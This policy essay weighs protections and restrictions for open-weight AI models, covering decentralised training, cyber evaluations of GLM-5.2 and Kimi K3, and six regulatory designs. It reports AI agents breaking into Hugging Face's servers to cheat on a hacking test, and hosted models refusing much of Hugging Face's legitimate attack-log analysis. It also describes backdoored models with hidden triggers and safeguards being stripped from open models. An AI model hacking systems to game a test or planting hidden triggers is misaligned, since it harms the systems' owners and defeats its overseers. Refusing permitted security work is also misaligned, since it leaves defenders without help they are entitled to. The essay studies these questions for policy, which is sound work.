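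Access to newer models is safer if developers in several countries publish them. Mistral released Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0 in December 2025, so Europe has at least one developer of very large open models. A Chinese government order against open releases would not stop Mistral or Nvidia, and an American law restricting them would not directly bind Mistral.

Most of these developers still depend on Nvidia chips and therefore on American export policy. Chinese developers have the strongest reason to change that. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips, and the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

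Commercial developers can also stop publishing models when it no longer suits them, which is a reason to fund public or non-profit developers. Two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025 under Apache 2.0, documented its training data and published its code. They excluded websites that had opted out of AI training and used a method to reduce word-for-word memorisation of text. These measures should make Apertus less vulnerable to copyright claims like those in Munich. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed 152 million dollars in 2025 to open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The EU-backed OpenEuroLLM project has a budget of 37.4 million euros.

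These sums could pay for more computing than one might expect. Kimi K2's training took about 3 × 10^24 operations. An H100 that works at 40 per cent of its peak speed does about 4 × 10^14 a second, so the run would need

3 × 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 2.1 million GPU-hours,

or about 6 million dollars at November's rent. That excludes failed experiments, data and salaries, which can cost far more than the final run.

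Computing power alone doesn't produce a competitive model. The largest version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, twice as many as Kimi K2 required. Yet in its developers' general language tests, Apertus scored only about as well as Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024. Public projects such as Apertus seem to lack experience and good training data more than they lack hardware.

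The House committees' proposed "national American open-weight initiative" would address part of this. Mint reports that it would combine public computing power and shared testing facilities with "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. This access amounts to distillation with permission. It may be the most valuable part of the plan, but it needs the consent of companies that sell closed models and would be helping a free competitor. Public funding also makes a developer depend on the government that pays for it, so one national programme would be less secure than several.

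Decentralised training is meant to work without a central owner. In ordinary training, thousands of chips in one building exchange results after every step. Internet connections are too slow for this, so in a decentralised run each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites exchange compressed summaries of what changed and combine the results. The start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model this way in late 2024, using up to 112 H100 chips on three continents.

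The largest published run appears to be Covenant-72B, from March 2026, in which participants across the internet trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That took

6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 5 × 10^23 operations,

about a sixth of Kimi K2's total, and the result was roughly as good as Llama 2 70B from 2023. The participants used powerful data-centre accelerators, so an export rule or a ban on companies could still reach many of them.

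Updating an existing model is more realistic. In May 2025 Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model that contributors in many places had trained further to improve its mathematics and coding. The gains over the original were small, but if developers stopped publishing new weights, users could pool their machines in this way to keep improving the last good model they had.

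## Which models continued access should cover

The protections described so far work whether or not a model is safe. An irrevocable licence and mirrors in several countries would keep a harmless translation model available after an unjustified ban, but they would also preserve access to a model that turned out to help people make a pathogen. Anyone who designs a protection therefore has to decide which models it should cover.

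### The case for protection

Much of the public argument dates from July 2026, when US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models after the launch of Kimi K3. On 22 July a new start-up group, the Little Tech Association, sent letters to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the White House science chief, Michael Kratsios. The group asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, according to The Next Web. The signatories, who included the start-up investor Y Combinator, cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products, as the Atlantic Council article notes. The survey covered only the group's own network, so it is weak evidence about American companies overall.

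Larger companies published their own letter two days later, and more than 250 organisations eventually signed it. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that open weights lower costs, increase competition and keep customers from being locked into one provider. It adds that outsiders can find and fix flaws in an open model, while a few closed models would be "single points of failure". The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability.

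Most signatories would gain from this policy. *AI is Oil, Not God*, from the business newsletter Not Boring, points out that they either make open models or sell products that go with them, such as Nvidia's chips and Dell's machines. DoorDash, which uses Chinese models, also signed. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By then their absence from the letter had become a news story, which may explain why they supported a policy that seems to go against their interests. The number of signatures therefore adds little support to the letter's arguments, though they could still be right.

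Events in June lent some support to the argument about dependence. An AFP story in Dawn reports that Anthropic switched off two models for all its customers and that OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6. It also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55 to 33 per cent between January and June. Most of that period preceded the restrictions, so price probably explains more of the fall than fear of losing access.

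Researchers also need models they can inspect and modify. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said that losing all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Government testers rely on open weights as well. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, downloaded Zhipu's model from Hugging Face and ran it on cloud servers it controlled for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). When CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot had published the weights, they could run only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

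### What Hugging Face did with a Chinese model

Supporters of open models often cite a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which AI agents broke into the company's servers. OpenAI later disclosed that the agents were its own models. They were searching for information that would let them cheat on a test of hacking ability. In the usual account, hosted models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack, so the company used a Chinese open model instead.

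Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supports this account. The company first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events with leading models through commercial services, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the passwords and keys in the log on its systems. The disclosure doesn't name the models that blocked the work. According to Fortune (2026), a later Hugging Face report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they "refused a large part of that work", so they may not have refused all of it.

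Some people draw conclusions from the story that the statement does not support. GLM-5.2 helped to reconstruct the attack, but Hugging Face does not credit it with detecting or stopping the intrusion. The company, whose business depends on open models and which signed the July letter, also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A provider could solve part of the problem by giving vetted security teams a hosted model with looser safeguards, but the teams would still have to send the provider the passwords that were stolen from them.

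The incident is good evidence that a defender may need a capable model on its own machines. But an attacker can use the same model. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it in developing software exploits.

### The case for restriction

Anyone running an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. In tests that the Financial Times reported in 2026, safeguards were removed from open models within minutes. CAISI also warns that users who host a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well these resist hostile prompts. CAISI measured GLM-5.2's refusals only by prompting it, so the results understate how easily someone could misuse the model.

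The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, adds that people can run open models where nobody monitors their use, and that developers cannot recall released weights.

How much this matters depends on what the models can do. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in cyber ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model only four months older. Kimi K3 was stronger. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, and on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

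| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws for which it took full control of the program | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems without human help once someone gave it a way in. They noted that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result probably overstates what K3 could do against a well-run company.

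The evidence on biology is thinner. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested. But CAISI did not score the answers for correctness, and a detailed wrong answer would not help anyone make a pathogen. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 did not cover biology. According to the International AI Safety Report, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. An open-weight developer in the same position could add safeguards too, but users could remove them.

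A foreign developer could also hide harmful behaviour in a model. The House committees warned that ordinary security tests might miss such behaviour in Chinese models. Uren found this part of their report "a bit handwavy", because the same is true of any AI system. The criticism is fair, but the problem is real. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who did not know the trigger could easily have missed it.

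Evidence of sabotage in published Chinese models is much weaker. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that several of them write less secure code depending on who the user is, but this could be a side effect of training. The models also differ in their weaknesses. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced in 2025 that DeepSeek's models had security shortcomings and censored some answers, while GLM-5.2 withstood every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried.

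Hidden behaviour in a model mainly endangers the people who use it, so it is a better reason to keep the model out of sensitive systems than to ban it for everyone. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill from October 2026, takes this narrower approach. It would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

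### Anthropic's position and its critics

Anthropic did not sign the July letter, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei worries most that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States, and he thinks this danger is the same whether or not they publish the weights. His second worry is misuse in cyber and biological attacks, where he thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones. He argues that banning American companies from using open models would not reduce this risk, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He instead proposes keeping advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, cracking down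 on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

He disagrees with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. This seems a stronger objection than the usual one about hacking, since a software company can often release a fix within days.

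Critics see a commercial motive behind the same position. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei acknowledges that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but says this was never his goal. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, regards distillation as a form of learning and says that calling it theft is "nonsense". The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds it hard to understand why an industry that has been sued for training on allegedly pirated books would complain about distillation.

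The Next Web compares the signatories' position to Anthropic's protest in June against the restriction on its own models, which Anthropic opposed partly because other models had the same capability. The signatories make much the same case for open models. The comparison is limited because Anthropic could monitor and withdraw its models.

Amodei's testing rule could keep particular models closed, even though he doesn't call for a ban on open models as a category. A company whose hosted model fails a test can add a filter and try again, but an open-weight developer can't rely on a filter that users will remove. It may have to retrain the model without the dangerous knowledge or keep the weights private. Amodei mentions research on training models in separable parts, which might make such retraining easier and his rule much less burdensome for open developers.

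### Six designs and one borderline model

Suppose an American developer plans to publish the weights of a model that got the same scores as Kimi K3 on the cyber tests, and nobody has tested it on biology. The table shows how six kinds of rule would apply to it.

| Design | What happens to the model | Evidence that would favour the design |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of openness below a capability threshold | The developer publishes if the scores are under the line | Test scores predict real harm |
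| Testing before release | Publication waits for the biology results | Government testers find dangers that developers miss |
| Staged release | The developer offers it as a hosted service first and publishes later | Serious misuse shows up during the hosted stage |
| Penalties for harmful use | The developer publishes at once | Investigators can identify most offenders, and the harm is limited |
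| Protection for models already released | Nothing until publication; afterwards users may keep and run it | Recalls mostly affect people who obey the law |
| Time-limited orders with review | An official can delay publication, but must justify any extension | Tests can settle the doubt before the order expires |

The threshold rule turns on where the legislature draws the line. If the line is taking full control of a browser, the model is well below it. If the line is completing the simulated network attack even once, the model is above it, though possibly by luck. A model that really succeeds one time in ten will fail all ten attempts with a probability of

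0.9^10 ≈ 0.35.

So testers would have cleared the same model about a third of the time. A legislature that uses such a threshold should require many more attempts. It should also consider how much the model adds to what public models can already do. GLM-5.2 was available to everyone and reached step 11, so publishing this model would take attackers from step 11 to step 17. A threshold that ignored public models would overstate the effect of the release.

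The American AI Security Act, a bill that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in Congress on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to test a covered model before release. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but they could go ahead if it missed the deadline, so the agency could not block a release by failing to respond. Just Security published a proposal for one standard for all models, open or closed, American or foreign, which would also cover hidden triggers. NIST could issue the standard but could not make it binding.

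The existing federal scheme is a poor basis for either plan. It is voluntary, and Trump's executive order of 2 June rules out compulsory licensing. In early August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt. About a week later, the White House was reportedly preparing to include the powerful ones, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September, so a developer could not look up which version applied.

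The testers also have little money. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story in Spanish, reports that CAISI, which has been renamed, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has no permanent head, and in August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing reports. If a compulsory regime relied on unpublished tests, developers would struggle to challenge a refusal and the public could not check an approval.

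Staged release resembles what Moonshot did with K3. The company launched the hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and the American and British institutes released their findings in between. Eleven days is too short for much misuse to appear. A longer stage would provide more evidence, but only about a model with its safeguards on, so testers would also need a version without them. The Manhattan Institute suggests that laboratories could cooperate against distillation without breaking antitrust law if they promised to publish capable open versions of their models on a schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The borderline model would then come out later than planned, but users would know roughly when to expect it.

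The Atlantic Council article favors penalties for misuse, arguing that governments should regulate "conduct, not code". Penalties work best when investigators can find the offender. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity in its own systems. If a criminal had been running an open model on private machines, no provider would have had records to check. Even with severe sentences, prosecution would also be a weak response to a pandemic.

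A rule that protects models already released would most help the US company in the earlier sections, which could keep running its copy of a Chinese model. It also fits Amodei's point about bad actors. However, developers would hurry to publish before any new restriction took effect, and someone could train a protected model further for a harmful purpose. The rule should therefore cover possession and ordinary use of the released version, but not every later modification. It need not require a hub to keep offering the files for download.

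Time-limited orders make sense because the two possible mistakes differ. If officials wrongly delay a model, users lose some weeks of it. If they wrongly let a dangerous one out, they cannot undo the release. Say there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is dangerous and the tests would detect the danger half the time. (Both numbers are invented.) A 60-day delay then has a

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

chance of preventing the harm, or one in 200. It is worth imposing if the harm would be more than 200 times as large as the benefit of having the model for those 60 days, which comes to about 33 years of benefit. A pandemic would exceed that by a wide margin. A rise in break-ins at small companies might not, especially if GLM-5.2 already makes many of them possible.

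The calculation holds only if nobody else publishes an equivalent model in the meantime. If a Chinese laboratory would publish one within three months, an American order would only postpone the harm, which is why Amodei thinks testing must be global and include China. The calculation also depends on the order ending. In June, Anthropic's customers could not have known how long Commerce's restrictions would last. They would be spared that uncertainty if an order had a fixed expiry date and a judge had to see new evidence before extending it.

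Judged on the cyber results alone, the borderline model should probably be published, because it is well behind the leading closed models and only moderately ahead of an open one. The missing biology results could reverse that. The most useful evidence would come from a controlled trial in which novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that need the same skills as harmful ones. Some would use the model with its safeguards removed, and others would use only the internet and existing open models. If the first group did no better, the case for delay would be weak. If it did much better, the developer should keep the weights private, because penalties after the fact would come too late.
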